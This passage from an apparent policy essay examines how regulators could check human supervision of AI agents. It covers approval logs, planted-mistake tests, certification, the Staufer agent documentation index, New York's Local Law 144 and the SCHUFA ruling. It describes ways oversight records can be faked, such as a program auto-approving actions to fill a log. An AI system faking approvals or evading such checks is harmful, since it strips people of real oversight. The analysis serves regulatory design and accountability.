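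Inspecting an agent's code costs little and is safe, and a regulator could do it before anyone switches the agent on. It would show whether the shop's runtime can block a payment until somebody clicks to approve it, but not that the manager turned off the block in the last hour of the day, or whether the employee read the claims. Inspectors would also need access to the code, which most companies keep secret.

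### Records of approvals

Records made while the agent runs can fill part of this gap. A log of approvals would show the hour when nobody approved anything, and could also show how long each request stayed on the screen. An employee who approved 400 claims in a day at five seconds each would have spent 33 minutes on them, which no inspector should accept as careful review.

But a slow click can be as careless as a quick one, because the employee may have been doing something else. The share of decisions that the employee overrules is also hard to interpret. If the agent gets eight of its 400 claims wrong, a perfect reviewer overrules 2% of its decisions, and so does someone who overrules eight at random. Counts of interruptions are just as ambiguous.

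A better test would mix in some claims with known mistakes and stop them before they reached any customer. If the employee caught 20 out of 50, the true catch rate would probably be between about 28% and 54%. That range is wide, but it clearly distinguishes this employee from one who catches almost nothing. The shop would have to make the planted claims look ordinary, or staff would learn to spot them.

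An inspector also needs to trust the records. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that logs every decision to permit or block an action, along with a code identifying the version of the rules in force. Such a log would show when the shop relaxed its rules. However, the prototype has no way to detect tampering, so a dishonest business might be able to alter the log undetected. Joshi and colleagues also cite an advisory from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its allies, which calls for a durable record of what an agent did and under whose authority.

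### Outside certification

A regulator with few technical staff could have an outside body examine the code and the records. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes the objective "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". According to Joshi and colleagues, such standards specify what a company must control but not how its software should do it. The certifier would therefore have to distinguish a payment block in the runtime from a written instruction like Lemkin's.

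A certificate also describes an agent only as it was on the day it was examined. The shop could change a permission the next morning, and the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose have the same limitation. Certification therefore seems better suited to showing that a product *can* enforce supervision and keep reliable records than to showing that a particular shop supervises its agent.

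### What developers disclose

Outsiders currently have little information about how closely people supervise agents. Staufer and colleagues collected public documents and wrote to the developers, but they did not test the agents. They included only agents that reached at least autonomy level 2, so their results don't show how autonomous agents are in general.

Within this group, the general chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and waited for the user after each set of actions. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five gave users little chance to step in before the task was finished. The level changed most on business platforms, where a person builds the agent at level 1 or 2 but it often runs at levels 3 to 5 once in use. A new email or a database change can then start it with nobody involved.

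| What Staufer and colleagues found in the documentation | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No stop option, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| A summary of its reasoning, without detailed records | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
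| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

Developers had published nothing for 135 of the index's 240 entries on safety and evaluation. An agent may have features that its developer hasn't documented, and only four companies sent substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues asked for corrections. The index also describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and some will have changed. Still, a shop might be unable to prove that it had supervised its agent well if the agent didn't produce usable records.

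### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried a rule that depends partly on how much people rely on a machine. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has covered software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

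According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's law applies if an employer relies only on an AI tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and the CV 25%, the law applies. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, as long as the score never overrules another conclusion. The same tool still affects who gets the job, and applicants cannot see the weights.

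Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

This doesn't mean that the other 95% broke the law. An employer without a visible audit might:

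- not use such a tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool was outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but be withholding it;
- have notified applicants by email or post;
- have posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law because they cannot tell whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 firms that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, and one firm reported that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply.

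There is better evidence that employers withheld bad results. US regulators treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that threshold. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, possibly most, fail this test. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit is different from exaggerating the role of human judgement, and employers could also do it under a rule based on the presence of AI.

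The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the law was only a few months old. But publication remained limited. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit made public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

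Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these problems concerned the audits' quality and the auditors' independence. A requirement for outside certification could therefore fail if nobody checks the certifiers. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review couldn't show whether other employers had wrongly decided that the law didn't cover them.

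The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints. This leaves a serious gap, because applicants who don't know that an employer uses a hiring tool have no reason to complain.

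New York's experience is strong evidence against letting companies decide privately whether they have enough human involvement to fall outside a law. It is weaker evidence against supervision-based rules in general, because poor enforcement and the lack of a central register would have weakened other kinds of rules too.

### A score that counts as a decision

Companies can also divide a decision between them so that neither appears to have automated it. A German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

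In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The CJEU was concerned about circumvention. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because its work was only preparatory. The lender could not explain the score either, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Neither company would then have to give the applicant an explanation, despite the applicant's right to one.

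The same reasoning could apply if the shop bought a service whose agent recommends which customers may pay in instalments. If staff followed 970 of every 1,000 recommendations to refuse credit, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, even though an employee made each refusal.

This test is practical because a regulator can compare recommendations with outcomes without knowing what the employee was thinking. Some careful reviewers will also fail it, since an employee who checks everything will still agree with a very accurate agent nearly every time. That seems acceptable when the consequence is that customers get an explanation and can contest the decision, but it would be harder to justify if the consequence were a fine for poor supervision.

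Someone still has to establish how strongly people rely on the output. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. That description was clear-cut, and the ruling doesn't settle what happens if lenders follow a low score in, say, 70% of cases.

### Ways to make evasion harder

One remedy is to define meaningful review in the law. California's privacy rules do this by requiring reviewers to have knowledge, other information and the authority to change the decision. This rules out the crudest evasion, having someone approve decisions they have no power to refuse. But New York's detailed definition was hard to enforce because it depended on how much weight the employer gave each factor, which only the employer knew. A definition works better if it refers to facts that leave a record, such as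 what the reviewer's screen showed, how many cases they handled in an hour, and whether they could refuse a decision without a manager's signature.

Another option is to place the burden of proof on the deployer. New York could require every employer that uses hiring software to post either an audit or a short public statement explaining why the law does not apply to it. An employer known to use such software would then be in breach if it had posted neither. This addresses null compliance directly, and it is fair because the employer holds the evidence. Data protection law provides a precedent, since it requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the basic principles, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case. However, companies could all file the same standard paragraph, so a regulator would have to check some of the statements and penalise false ones.

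A stricter version would presume that nobody supervised an action unless a log records the supervision. Cihon and colleagues' scale similarly gives an agent without logs the highest autonomy score for that feature. In the shop, the 350 refund decisions with a recorded approval would count as supervised, and the 50 from the last hour would not. The inspector would no longer have to assign the whole shop to one setting.

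The presumption would be hard on a careful owner whose software keeps no records, so a legislature could require suppliers to build in logs before applying it to small businesses. The greater danger is that shops would click "approve" just to fill the log, or even have a second program do it after a convincing 72 seconds. Logs are therefore much better evidence that nobody approved an action than that somebody checked it, and a shop seeking lighter duties for careful review should also have to pass a test such as the one with planted mistakes.

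Wright and colleagues prefer to remove most of the employer's discretion by basing the law's coverage on the system's purpose. The law would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claimed to use it. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by saying that their own judgement mattered more than the score. But an employer who really does treat the score as a minor factor would need the same audit as one who follows it blindly. Wright and colleagues accept that the present exemption may encourage employers to rely less on these tools, and their proposal would remove that incentive.
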